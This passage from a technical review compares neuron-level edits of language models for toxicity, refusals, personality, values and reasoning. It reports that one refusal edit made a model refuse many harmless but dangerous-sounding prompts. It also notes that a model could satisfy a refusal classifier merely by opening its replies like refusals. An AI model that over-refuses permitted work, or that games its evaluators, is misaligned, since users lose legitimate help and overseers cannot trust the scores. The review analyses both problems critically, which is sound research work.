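|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 79.1 | 35.9 | 6.10 | n/a |
| Supervised fine-tuning (LoRA) | 34.4 | 86.7 | 22.9 | 10.5 | 6.9 hours |
| DPO | 8.5 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 6.67 | 6.9 hours |
| Model Surgery | 5.2 | 39.9 | 34.9 | 6.53 | 0.5 hours |

Model Surgery reduced toxicity the most and lowered the general score by one point. The score on MMLU, an exam benchmark, didn't change, and the largest drop was 2.5 points on multilingual questions. Model Surgery also needed less memory than supervised fine-tuning, 29.6 gigabytes compared with 38.1. The speed advantage is 4.8 times in the paper's text, but nearly 14 times when calculated from the times in its table.

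Supervised fine-tuning looks worse here than it should. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on comments labelled non-toxic but found that some were full of insults, which probably explains why fine-tuning raised toxicity on ToxiGen. Their probe was trained on the same faulty labels and still worked, perhaps because a probe only has to find the average difference between two large groups of comments, while fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate individual ones. The edit therefore has a practical advantage when labels are poor, but this result doesn't show how it compares with fine-tuning on clean data.

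DPO is the fairer comparison. It came close to Model Surgery on RealToxicityPrompts, did slightly better on general benchmarks and did much worse on ToxiGen. It raised perplexity by only 9%. In Yang's experiment, by contrast, DPO roughly doubled Llama 3.1's perplexity, from about 7 to about 15. That training run may have been badly tuned, which may partly explain the neuron edit's advantage in fluency.

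Wang and colleagues ran both of the controls one would want, with informative results.

| Edit | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 79.1 |
| Random direction, chosen neurons | 41.2 | 76.9 |
| Probe direction, random neurons | 15.0 | 74.5 |
| Probe direction, chosen neurons | 5.2 | 39.9 |

On RealToxicityPrompts, adding the probe direction to random neurons achieved almost 80% of the full reduction in toxicity, so the direction mattered more than the choice of neurons. On ToxiGen, using random neurons achieved only 12% of the full reduction. ToxiGen's prompts lead the model towards hostile statements about minorities, often without swear words. Reducing this subtler kind of toxicity seems to require the right neurons as well as the right direction.

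The benchmarks don't measure some of the damage to the writing. When a prompt broke off after "pain-in-the", the original model supplied the usual word, while the edited model with α = 1 continued with "-soul", which is no longer rude but isn't quite idiomatic English. The edit also worked less well on the much larger Llama 2 70B. Toxicity fell from 43.5 to 11.8 on RealToxicityPrompts, but only from 84.2 to 67.7 on ToxiGen.

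### Refusing hateful and criminal requests

A chat model should also refuse harmful requests, even polite ones. Model Surgery used a probe trained on 500 responses to such requests to raise the Llama 2 chat model's refusal rate from 64.6% to 77.4% on jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training. Edits of this size can also weaken safety training.

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, added refusal behavior by setting weights to zero. They edited rows of weight matrices, where a row is the set of weights that produces one output number. An MLP neuron's w_gate and w_in are each one row. The neuron's activation is a product of a term from each, so zeroing either row makes the activation 0 on every input. This is the zero ablation described in the first section. Other rows belong to attention blocks or to the output matrix and don't correspond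 to neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, nearly 78% of the rows that one attribution method ranked in the top 1% were w_gate or w_in rows.

Eswar and colleagues started with 64 harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one. For each request, they measured how strongly the model favoured words that open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", over words that open a compliant reply, such as "Sure". They then estimated how much each row contributed to compliance, using integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output and divides the score among the units in each earlier layer. They ranked rows by how much more they supported compliance on harmful requests than on harmless ones, minus a penalty for rows that matter to ordinary text. For hateful and criminal requests, they zeroed the top 1% or 2% of rows, up to about 27,500 in Llama 3.1 8B.

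On 500 new harmful prompts, the edited model refused between 82% and 95% of hateful and criminal requests. The original had refused 49% of the hateful ones. Zeroing equally many random rows in each layer did much worse than zeroing the rows chosen with LRP, by 54 percentage points for hateful requests and 66 for criminal ones, so the choice of rows mattered. The two attribution methods shared only 3% to 6% of their top rows, yet both worked. (A later section discusses neurons that can replace one another.)

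A model that refuses everything would also do well on harmful prompts, so Eswar and colleagues tested for over-refusal. On 500 harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones, the edited model refused at most 8%. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,000 prompts that sound harmful but aren't, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

The second result, on OR-Bench-Hard, deserves more weight. Eswar and colleagues tried 36 settings for each edit and considered only those that kept refusals on the matched harmless prompts to 10% or less, so the 8% was partly guaranteed. They seem to have chosen the settings on the same prompts they used for the reported scores. They did not use OR-Bench-Hard to choose them. The edited model apparently refuses requests that sound dangerous, whether or not they are. Its refusal rate of 76% to 98% on another set of harmful requests, covering 45 categories, also fits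 this explanation.

The edit also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 22 to 34 percentage points. Getting the model to refuse improper medical and legal requests sometimes required zeroing about 10% of the rows, after which it could not solve any of the mathematics problems. A single classifier judged the refusals. It responds to typical refusal phrases, which the method also used to choose the rows. Eswar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy both the classifier and the selection method by learning only to open its replies like refusals.

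The researchers mark the edited models as not for deployment and suggest that a production version would use milder settings, followed by further training. They didn't fine-tune a model to make the same refusals, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning would have caused less over-refusal for the same gain.

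## Neuron edits and steering vectors for values and personality

Developers may also want to change traits that are neither good nor bad in themselves, such as how outgoing a chatbot sounds or how much its advice favours tradition. A common way to do this without training is to add a steering vector to a whole layer, which changes thousands of coordinates. Several recent studies claim that changing a small share of the neurons shifts the trait just as much with fewer side effects.

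### Steering vectors from paired prompts

Rimsky and colleagues (2024) introduced a widely used recipe called Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA). It needs pairs of texts that match as closely as possible, except that one shows the trait and the other shows its opposite. The researcher runs the model on both texts in each of N pairs, records the residual stream r at a chosen layer, and averages the differences:

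s = (1/N) · Σ (r⁺ − r⁻)

While the model writes, a small piece of code adds γ·s to the stream at that layer. The coefficient γ sets the strength, and a negative γ pushes the model towards the opposite trait.

Suppose the stream has two coordinates. A pair of texts about holidays gives (3, 1) and (1, 1.2), and a pair about work gives (2, 4) and (0.4, 3.6). The differences are (2, −0.2) and (1.6, 0.4), so the steering vector is their average, (1.8, 0.1). The second coordinate nearly cancels because it depends mainly on the topic, which both texts in a pair share. Any other consistent difference between the paired texts stays in the vector. If the texts written to favour achievement also tend to mention power, the vector will push the model towards power as well.

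A linear probe can supply the direction instead. A method called ConVA does this, and also computes a separate strength for each prompt.

### DPN-LE: shifting 0.5% of the neurons

In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the contrastive method to MLP neurons and kept only the neurons that differed most. They worked with the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), mainly in Llama 3 8B Instruct.

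For each trait, they took 1,000 questions and placed each one after a description of a high-trait person, then after a description of a low-trait person. They recorded the activations at the prompt's last token, before the model had written any reply. For each neuron, they computed the average difference s and a standardised version of it, Cohen's d:

s = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

d = s/σ

where σ is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. A neuron that averages 0.9 on high-trait prompts and 0.5 on low-trait ones, with σ = 0.4, has s = 0.4 and d = 1. A neuron with averages of 0.05 and 0.01 and σ = 0.04 also has d = 1, but its s is only 0.04, so shifting it by that amount would do little.

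DPN-LE keeps a neuron if |d| is above 0.8 and |s| is in the top 0.5%. This leaves about 72 of the 14,336 neurons in each of 20 layers, or roughly 1,400 in all. To strengthen the trait, the edit is

h′ = h + γ·s

and to weaken it, the edit subtracts γ·s instead. A weighted version multiplies each shift by a number between 0.75 and 1, which is higher for neurons with a larger |d|.

Adding constants to neurons is equivalent to adding a fixed steering vector to the block's output, as the first section showed. DPN-LE is therefore also a steering method, with vectors built from the output weights of about 72 neurons per layer. This raises the question of whether such a sparse vector works better than a dense one.

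The condition on d matters little. On average, 29% of neurons in layer 12 meet it, and in the two noisiest cases it removed only 1% to 4% of the neurons that had passed the size test. The 29% figure also fits poorly with the paper's premise that most neurons have nothing to do with personality.

To test the edits, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the model's answers to open questions, on a scale from 1 to 10, for fluency and for how strongly they expressed the trait. The table shows averages over the five traits. NPTI is an earlier neuron edit, and PAS adjusts attention heads. Zheng and colleagues copied the scores for these two methods from an earlier paper.

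| Method on Llama 3 8B | Trait | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a few adjectives | 8.69 | 9.83 |
| Prompt with a full personality description | 9.35 | 9.90 |
| PAS | 6.93 | 9.94 |
| NPTI (about 20,000 neurons) | 9.43 | 9.86 |
| DPN-LE (about 1,400 neurons) | 9.11 | 9.08 |

A written description of the personality scored higher than DPN-LE on both measures. On Qwen2.5-7B, the traits were expressed more strongly with DPN-LE than with either prompt (8.89, compared with 8.44 and 8.19).

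The argument for DPN-LE therefore depends on its side effects. The unedited Llama model solved 75.4% of school mathematics problems. NPTI lowered this score by an average of 16.0 percentage points when strengthening a trait and 40.8 points when weakening one, while DPN-LE lowered it by 10.3 and 5.1 points. On general-knowledge questions, DPN-LE reduced accuracy slightly more than NPTI did, and its weighted version reduced it slightly less.

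These figures don't compare the methods at equal strength. The mathematics losses come from DPN-LE with γ = 0.8, which gave an average trait score of only 8.02. The score of 9.11 in the table apparently comes from the best γ for each trait and direction, which ranged from 0.8 to 1.5. A weaker edit would probably do less damage, so it is unclear how much of DPN-LE's advantage would remain if it changed personality as much as NPTI does.

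DPN-LE also did worse on a multiple-choice personality questionnaire, scored by how far the model's answers were from those of particular people. Its total distance was 6.75, compared with 3.50 for NPTI and 5.96 for a prompt with a few examples. NPTI had an advantage here because it chose its neurons using the same people's answers to a shorter questionnaire. Still, a model can sound extraverted in its writing without answering a questionnaire as a particular extravert would.

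### Does editing fewer neurons protect fluency?

Zheng and colleagues didn't compare DPN-LE with a whole-layer steering vector. In their closest experiment, they varied the share of neurons edited while keeping γ at 1. Raising the share from 0.5% to 3% barely changed the average trait score (8.59 to 8.68) but cut fluency from 9.33 to 7.78. They concluded that editing a small set of specific neurons works better than editing a larger set.

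But shifting six times as many neurons with the same γ is also a stronger edit. A fairer comparison is between the wider edit and a narrower one with a higher γ. Each cell below gives the trait score, then fluency.

| Trait | 0.5% of neurons, γ = 1.2 | 3% of neurons, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 8.77 / 9.56 | 9.00 / 9.42 |
| Conscientiousness | 8.61 / 9.00 | 8.62 / 9.11 |
| Openness | 8.97 / 5.56 | 8.87 / 6.77 |
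| Neuroticism | 9.85 / 9.10 | 9.70 / 8.45 |
| Extraversion | 8.07 / 7.61 | 7.22 / 5.16 |

The wider edit offers a similar or better trade-off for agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, but a worse one for neuroticism and extraversion. Both edits are too strong for extraversion, though, since the narrow one scored higher on both measures with γ = 1 (8.39 and 9.20). The wider one might also have done better with a lower γ. These results give little evidence that sparsity itself protects fluency.

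One reason may be that a sparse edit has to push each neuron further. At γ = 1, the edit shifts a neuron by the full gap between its low-trait and high-trait averages. If an ordinary prompt leaves the neuron halfway between them, γ = 0.5 would already bring it to its high-trait average, and the settings that worked best were well above 0.5. At γ = 1.5, average fluency fell to 5.42. The paper also doesn't include a control that edits the same number of random neurons.

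### NeVA: scaling neurons that point towards a value

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, did compare their neuron edit, NeVA, with whole-layer steering. They worked with the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include achievement, power, benevolence and tradition. NeVA has three steps:

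1. For each value, train a linear probe on the residual stream in each layer, using 70 of 100 paired examples. Keep the layers where the probe is right at least 95% of the time on the other 30 pairs. Let w be the probe's direction.
2. In each of these layers, choose the 3% of neurons whose output weights v have the largest cosine similarity with w, whether positive or negative. In Llama 3 8B, that is about 430 neurons per layer.
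3. While the model runs, change each chosen neuron's activation to h′ = h·(1 + sign(h)·sign(cos(v, w))·β), where β is usually 0.9.

Since h·sign(h) is |h|, the last formula is the same as

h′ = h + β·|h|·sign(cos(v, w))

With β = 0.9, an activation of −2 becomes −0.2 if the neuron's output weights point towards the value and −3.8 if they point away from it. Both changes move the residual stream towards the value. Unlike DPN-LE's shifts, the edit leaves an activation of zero unchanged.

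NeVA uses almost the same rule as another team's edit that imitated DPO, described in the previous section. That edit changed 55% of neurons by 1%, while NeVA changes 3% of the neurons in the chosen layers by about 90%.

The researchers asked 100 open questions about each value, each posing a dilemma, and GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each answer favoured the value. The control success rate is the percentage of answers that did, and the fluency rate is the percentage without obvious grammatical errors. The baselines were CAA, ConVA and LoRA fine-tuning.

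NeVA had the highest success rate for each of the ten values in Llama 3 8B, with fluency above 97%. For achievement, the rate was 6% before editing, 28% with ConVA and 52% with NeVA. Editing the same number of random neurons left the success rate close to that of the unedited model, so the choice of neurons mattered.

The abstract also claims that NeVA does less damage to general ability, but the results on the MMLU exam are mixed. Before editing, Llama 3 8B scored 65.7%, Llama 2 13B scored 49.2% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.6%. The table shows each method's change in percentage points.

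| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 13B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeVA | −1.6 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| ConVA | −1.6 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| CAA | −0.7 | +0.7 | −6.9 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −2.7 | −2.0 | −2.4 |

NeVA consistently lowered the score less than fine-tuning did. Compared with CAA, a steering method, it lowered the score more on both Llama models and much less on Qwen.

It is also unclear how well the success rate measures a value. The judge's instructions count an answer that weighs both sides as a failure, so one-sided advice scores better. One question asked whether David should help a friend move house if it meant missing a weekend away with his partner. With CAA or ConVA, the model set out the considerations, but with NeVA it began "Of course!" and offered packing tips, and the part of the answer shown doesn't mention the partner. In all four questions printed in the paper, the proposed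 option also fits the value being tested, so an edit that only made the model more likely to agree would raise the score for every value.

### Measuring leakage between values

Yang and colleagues call it "value leakage" when steering towards one value also strengthens another. Let C_j be the success rate for value j. The leakage from value i to value j is

leak(i→j) = max(0, C_j after steering towards i − C_j before)

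They divide this by the gain, which is how much the same method raises C_j when it steers towards j itself, to get the normalised leakage ratio. Averaged over all 90 pairs of values, the ratio was 0.673 for ConVA and 0.402 for NeVA, about 40% lower.

Dividing leakage by the gain favours the stronger method, because the same leakage produces a lower ratio. NeVA raised the success rate for achievement by 46 points and ConVA raised it by 22. If steering towards power raised achievement by 15 points under both methods, the ratio would be 0.33 for NeVA and 0.68 for ConVA. If NeVA's gains were typically twice as large as ConVA's, its lower average ratio would mean more leakage in percentage points.

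The ratio measures side effects per unit of benefit, but leakage need not grow in proportion to the gain. A better test would adjust the methods until their gains match, then compare their leakage. This looks feasible because NeVA's settings change its gain. Its success rate for achievement fell to 36% with β = 0.6, and to 33% when it edited 1% of neurons instead of 3%. The ratio also counts any fall in another value as zero, so it ignores unintended suppression.

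The researchers also measured where leakage occurs. Schwartz's theory sorts the ten values into broader groups, and they added up the leakage between each pair of groups, then divided each group's figures by that group's total. NeVA's leakage stayed mostly within a group, while ConVA's spread more widely. Because of the division, these figures show the pattern of leakage but not its size.

The steering baselines seem to have had an advantage in tuning, since they had separate settings for each value while NeVA used nearly the same settings throughout. However, ConVA's ten settings are identical in all three models, so it was probably not tuned separately for each model. The leakage comparison omits CAA, which was tuned for each model and usually steered better than ConVA.

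### Choosing coefficients and editing opposing units

DPN-LE and NeVA both edit units on either side of a trait, using one overall strength. *Sparse Activation Editing for Reliable Instruction Following in Narratives* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a separate coefficient for each unit. Its units are SAE features, which are directions found by a sparse autoencoder, rather than neurons. The task was to keep a story realistic when the user tried to add something supernatural, such as a painting that comes to life.

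They chose 15 features that supported the instruction and 15 that opposed it, then searched for 30 coefficients using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores of the settings tried so far and uses it to pick the next one. The language model itself scored the results for following the instruction, avoiding needless refusals and writing well. The table shows how often the edited models followed the instruction.

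| Model | Unedited | Fixed offset | Optimised coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0% | 77.3% | 86.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.7% | 21.0% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.7% | 84.7% | 88.7% |

The fixed offset was each feature's average activation. It worked well in the larger models but not at all in the smallest. Zhao and colleagues didn't try tuning a single multiplier for the whole offset, so some of the benefit may come from finding the right overall strength rather than from treating features differently. Strength clearly mattered in an example where the model had to protect a secret key. A moderate edit made it refuse properly, but a much stronger one made it repeat the word "key" over and over.

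Editing both groups of features also worked better than editing either one alone. Llama 3.1 8B followed the instruction 76.7% of the time when only the supporting features were edited, 78.9% with only the opposing ones, and 86.0% with both. The two groups pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, so weakening the opposing features was not the same as strengthening the supporting ones. This is a reason to doubt edits that treat a low level of a trait as the opposite of a high level, as DPN-LE does by reversing the sign of s.

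Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, tested the same idea on actual neurons, using multiple-choice language tasks. They scored neurons with integrated gradients and shuffled the answer options to reduce the influence of lucky guesses. They then doubled the activations of helpful ("good") neurons, zeroed harmful ("bad") ones, or did both, always editing 100 neurons in total. In Llama 2 7B, accuracy rose by a relative 14.3% with good neurons alone, 10.8% with bad neurons alone and 16.7% with both, compared with 0.7% for random neurons.

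The advantage of combining the two edits is less certain than it looks. For the combined edit, Li and colleagues tried eleven ratios of good to bad neurons, from none to all, and reported the best result. That range includes both single-group edits, so the combination could hardly have done worse than either.

### One neuron against a whole layer

The most direct comparison comes from the investment study introduced in the first section. Park and colleagues gave each model equal numbers of good and bad news items about a company and asked it to choose between buying and selling. They measured its leaning as

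π = (buy − sell) / (buy + sell)

where "buy" and "sell" are the numbers of each answer. Qwen3-8B started at 0.575, a strong preference for buying, and subtracting 11.44 from one neuron's activation brought it to −0.010. The model still responded to evidence. When the researchers varied the balance of good and bad news, the edit moved the point at which the model switched from selling to buying but hardly changed how steeply its leaning rose with better news.

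They then calibrated CAA and Representation Engineering (RepE), which adds vectors to many layers, using the same prompts and scoring. Each method could move π steadily up or down in all five models. In three models, every method covered almost the full range from −1 to 1. The table shows the ranges for the other two. It also gives the number of statistically significant losses in 105 benchmark comparisons across all five models.

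| Method | Coordinates edited per token | Range in Llama 4 Scout | Range in DeepSeek-R1-14B | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 1 | −0.91 to 1.00 | −0.82 to 0.62 | 0 |
| CAA | 3,840–5,120 | −0.37 to 1.00 | −1.00 to 1.00 | 4 |
| RepE | 20,480–40,960 | −0.99 to 0.99 | −1.00 to 1.00 | 2 |

A single neuron gave roughly as much control as a whole-layer vector, with slightly fewer losses. This is better evidence than DPN-LE or NeVA offers, because the researchers calibrated the methods on the same scale. But the difference in side effects is small, and a choice between two words is easier to steer than a personality. Counting edited coordinates also makes the edit seem more local than it is, because, as the researchers note, the neuron's output weights spread the change across the whole residual stream.

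Most tests in these studies consist of one question and one reply, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine longer conversations. Park and colleagues tested longer inputs by inserting up to about 16,000 tokens of unrelated company transcripts before the material Qwen3-8B had to analyse. A written instruction to be pessimistic gradually lost its effect, while the neuron edit kept the model equally pessimistic throughout. A steering vector might have done the same, since it also acts at every token, but they didn't include one in this test.

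The model also researched companies by writing search queries, choosing passages to read and drafting a memo. Editing the neuron raised the share of queries for bad news by 88% relative to the unedited model, and the passages the model chose and the memo it wrote also became more negative.

However, the shift needed to make the model neutral depended on the task. It was −11.44 in the simple buy-or-sell test and −34.42 in the research task. The test with long transcripts used −42.34. The benchmarks covered only settings calibrated on the buy-or-sell test, so they may have missed damage from the larger shifts.

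## Changing a reasoning step in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues tried to change a single reasoning step, whereas the edits to values and personality changed the general character of a model's answers. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The question doesn't mention Texas, so the model presumably has to get from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas to Austin, before it writes anything. If separate neurons handle these two steps, editing the neurons for one step should change that step and leave the other working.

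Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had already traced how another model answers this kind of question. They used cross-layer transcoders, separately trained networks that imitate a model's MLP blocks with more interpretable units. Arora and colleagues wanted to know whether the model's own neurons would work as well.

### RelP: a gradient with some parts held constant

To find the neurons, they used an attribution method called RelP (relevance patching), which they developed at the same time as Jafari and colleagues (2025). Like the score in the first section, it multiplies a neuron's activation by a gradient. The difference is in how it computes the gradient. The model runs normally, but when RelP works backwards from the output, it treats three quantities as constants:

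- the number by which normalisation divides the residual stream
- the factor σ(x) in the Swish function, x·σ(x)
- the weights that attention gives to each token

Normalisation shows why this helps. Doubling every entry of the stream leaves the normalised stream unchanged. Multiplying each entry by its ordinary gradient and adding the results therefore gives zero, even though everything the next block receives comes from those entries. Holding the divisor constant makes the total equal what the block receives. Swish has a similar problem. At x = 2 it outputs 1.76, but its slope is 1.09, so slope times input gives 2.18. Holding σ(2) = 0.88 constant gives 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, which matches the output.

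Gated neurons need one more correction because their activation is a product. The neuron in the first section had sums of 2 and −1.5 and an activation of −2.64. Working backwards through the product gives each sum a score of −2.64, which counts the activation twice. RelP halves both scores to −1.32. With this "half rule", the scores in each layer add up to the same total.

RelP needs only one backward pass, while integrated gradients, the method used to find BERT's knowledge neurons, took ten in this study. However, RelP computes its scores on a simplified model that holds the divisors and attention weights constant. Zeroing a neuron in the actual model changes these too, so a neuron with a high score is only a candidate for editing.

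### From 257 neurons to six clusters

For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues attributed the sum of the five highest logits to the model's MLP neurons and kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of it. They excluded 12 neurons that were active on almost every prompt. This left 257 of the 458,752 neurons.

They then picked 23 neurons by hand, using descriptions that a language model had written for an earlier project. That project generated 20 descriptions of each neuron and kept the one that best helped another model predict the neuron's activations. Positive and negative activations have separate descriptions. The 23 neurons fell into six clusters.

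| Cluster | Neurons | Layers (0–31) | From the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Mainly Houston; places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | n/a |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | All mention "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | Words ending in "un" |

Arora and colleagues call it striking that the clusters match the categories Lindsey and colleagues had found. But the labels alone are weak evidence, because the researchers knew the categories when they chose the 23 neurons, and some descriptions fit their cluster loosely. The clusters also leave out the other 234 neurons that contributed to the answer.

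Editing the clusters gives better evidence. The researchers multiplied every activation in a cluster by the same coefficient and looked at the model's most probable next tokens. Suppressing the Texas cluster made the model name the capital of a different state, so the edit had changed which state the model was using without disturbing the rest of the task. Editing the Capital, Dallas, "say a capital" and "say Austin" clusters also changed the top answer, in ways that fitted their supposed roles.

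Editing the State cluster did not change the top answer. The paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps "capital" and "Dallas" are enough to suggest Austin without the word "state", or perhaps other neurons carry the same information.

These results come from one question, and the researchers chose a separate coefficient between −4 and 4 for each cluster. A coefficient of −4 reverses a neuron's contribution and makes it four times as large, which is a much stronger edit than switching the neuron off. Being able to choose the coefficient also makes it easier to find one that changes the answer. Arora and colleagues don't report a matched random control, but the Texas result is hard to explain as general damage, since a damaged model would be less likely to give another state's capital.

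### One neuron across fifty questions

The researchers tested one neuron more widely, L23/N8079 (neuron 8,079 in layer 23), which had the highest attribution score in the "say a capital" cluster. Its description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals." They multiplied its activation by each of nine coefficients from 0 to 2 on 50 questions like the one about Dallas, and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question.

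For most of the questions, changing this one coefficient could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas. Coefficients below 1 presumably caused the switch, since the neuron normally supports the capital. In this example, the edited model still completed the step from Dallas to Texas, but not the step from Texas to Austin.

Arora and colleagues conclude that the step from state to capital takes place inside the network and that this neuron is part of it. The neuron cannot perform the whole step, because its output weights are fixed and it pushes the residual stream along the same line whether the answer is Austin or Sacramento. It can favour capitals over states in general, or trigger a lookup of the capital in later layers, but something else must determine which capital.

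The researchers chose the neuron using the Texas question, so the other questions are a held-out test of that choice, although they all use the same wording. The experiment doesn't show how the edit affects other text, such as an article that mentions capitals in passing.

Not every operation has such a neuron. Arora and colleagues also asked the model for the opposites of six words in nine languages. They found neurons that represented particular languages, meanings such as "hot", and scales such as temperature, but none that represented "opposite" on every prompt. No neuron controlled the language of the answer by itself.

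### The case for learned features

Many researchers would have expected this search to fail because they regard individual neurons as the wrong units of analysis. For example, one often-cited neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to avoid this problem. An SAE reads a vector x from the model and computes a longer list of feature activations:

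f = g(W_enc·(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

Here g is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and training sets the matrix W_enc and the biases b_pre and b_enc. The SAE then rebuilds x by multiplying each feature's fixed direction by its entry in f and adding the results. Training pushes the SAE to rebuild x accurately with few active features, and researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one thing. To edit a feature, an engineer changes its entry in f, which adds a multiple of that feature's direction to the model's vector.

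Arora and colleagues list several drawbacks of SAEs. An SAE never reconstructs x perfectly, so part of the model's computation ends up in an error term that nobody can interpret. It takes extra training, and a new SAE may be needed whenever the model changes. A concept can also be divided among several features ("splitting"), or a specific feature can take over some of a general feature's cases ("absorption"). For example, a feature for place names might not respond to "Austin" because another feature already covers it.

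They also argue that earlier comparisons involving neurons were unfair, because the "neurons" tested were coordinates of an MLP block's output, after the output matrix had mixed the real neurons together.

### Two hundred neurons for grammar

The researchers compared the two kinds of unit on subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". After "The athlete that the managers like", it should assign a higher probability to "does" than to "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked units on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the ranking on 40 other pairs.

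The test keeps the highest-ranked units and replaces all other units of that kind with their average activations. Let m be the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the incorrect one. Then

faithfulness = (m_kept − m_none)/(m_full − m_none)

where m_full comes from the unedited model and m_none from a model with all the units averaged. If the unedited model's lead is 5, the fully averaged model's is 1, and the kept units give 4.6, faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. The researchers also ran the opposite test, averaging only the top-ranked units. The same formula should then give a value near 0, because a high value would mean that other units can do the job without them.

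Measuring neurons before the output matrix reduced the number needed by a factor of about 100. Neurons were still slightly behind SAE features when the researchers ranked both with integrated gradients. When they used RelP instead, the gap closed, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. Results on two Gemma 2 models were similar.

Two hundred neurons sufficed with the attention blocks working normally and the other neurons contributing their average activations. The same neuron at two token positions counted as two units. The sentences came from templates, so the relevant word was always in the same position.

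The result is also better evidence of how many neurons a task needs than of what else those neurons do. L30/N11158, one of the most important neurons for agreement, responds positively to the English pronoun "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns. Scaling the neuron's activation changes both responses. A parametric activation function that multiplies only positive activations by a coefficient could change just the response to "it", but Arora and colleagues didn't try this.

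### "Already clean"?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire made the much broader claim that most neurons in modern language models have one main function. He argued that researchers, including himself, had misread the evidence for polysemanticity.

The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped outline, since it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. He uses the term "recursive generalisation" for the way a neuron starts with one concept and acquires related ones during training. For example, a neuron in a language model responds first to "iy", then to "diy", then to "do it yourself".

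In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata classified neuron "poles", the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation. He estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He also returned to GPT-2 XL, where his team at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of neurons in 2023. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500.

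In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi warns against reading these figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because they come from different models and different methods of interpretation. Counting poles also makes neurons look easier to edit cleanly than they are. A neuron with one function when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative counts as two clean poles, but ordinary scaling affects both functions.

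Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. This matters for editing because inverting the InceptionV1 neuron to stop a classifier from misidentifying cars will also affect how it classifies cats, even if "V-shaped outline" is a good description of the neuron. Nanda also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete account of a neuron, since it may play a different role in combination with others.

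In a related study, Tigges and colleagues (2026) used a test of prediction instead of a judgement about meaning. They found that short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could predict when the neurons would be strongly active, as summarised in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026). This is useful evidence, but scaling also changes a neuron's weaker activations, which such descriptions may not cover.

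Edits to SAE features have also succeeded, though Nanda was not defending them. Goodfire itself used labelled SAE features in 2024 to change the output of Llama 3 8B while trying to limit the loss of performance, as described in *understanding and steering llama 3*. The edits by Zhao and colleagues in the previous section, which kept stories realistic, also used SAE features and worked well in Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues compared how many neurons and how many SAE features a task needs, but not how well edits to each work. To settle which is better to edit, researchers would need to make the same change both ways, at equal strength, and measure the side effects. For now, the agreement results justify trying neurons first, since they require no extra training.

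### Turning a 6 into a 7

Arithmetic allows a stricter test of whether neurons have the roles assigned to them, because almost any damage can make a model get a sum wrong, but it will rarely produce a wrong digit chosen in advance. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, tried to make Llama 3 8B produce such a digit.

They built on work by Nikankin and colleagues (2024), who had concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a simple pattern, such as "the answer ends in 6", and the neurons that detect it make matching answers more probable. Many such patterns together single out one number. Du and colleagues used sums such as 120 + 16, with results below 1,000, and proceeded in three steps:

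1. They replaced each neuron's activation in layers 16 to 31 with its activation on a different problem, one neuron at a time, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. They kept the 320 neurons with the largest effect.
2. They trained a linear classifier to predict the last digit of the sum from the activations of these 320 neurons. It was right more than 90% of the time. For each digit, they ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in the classifier.
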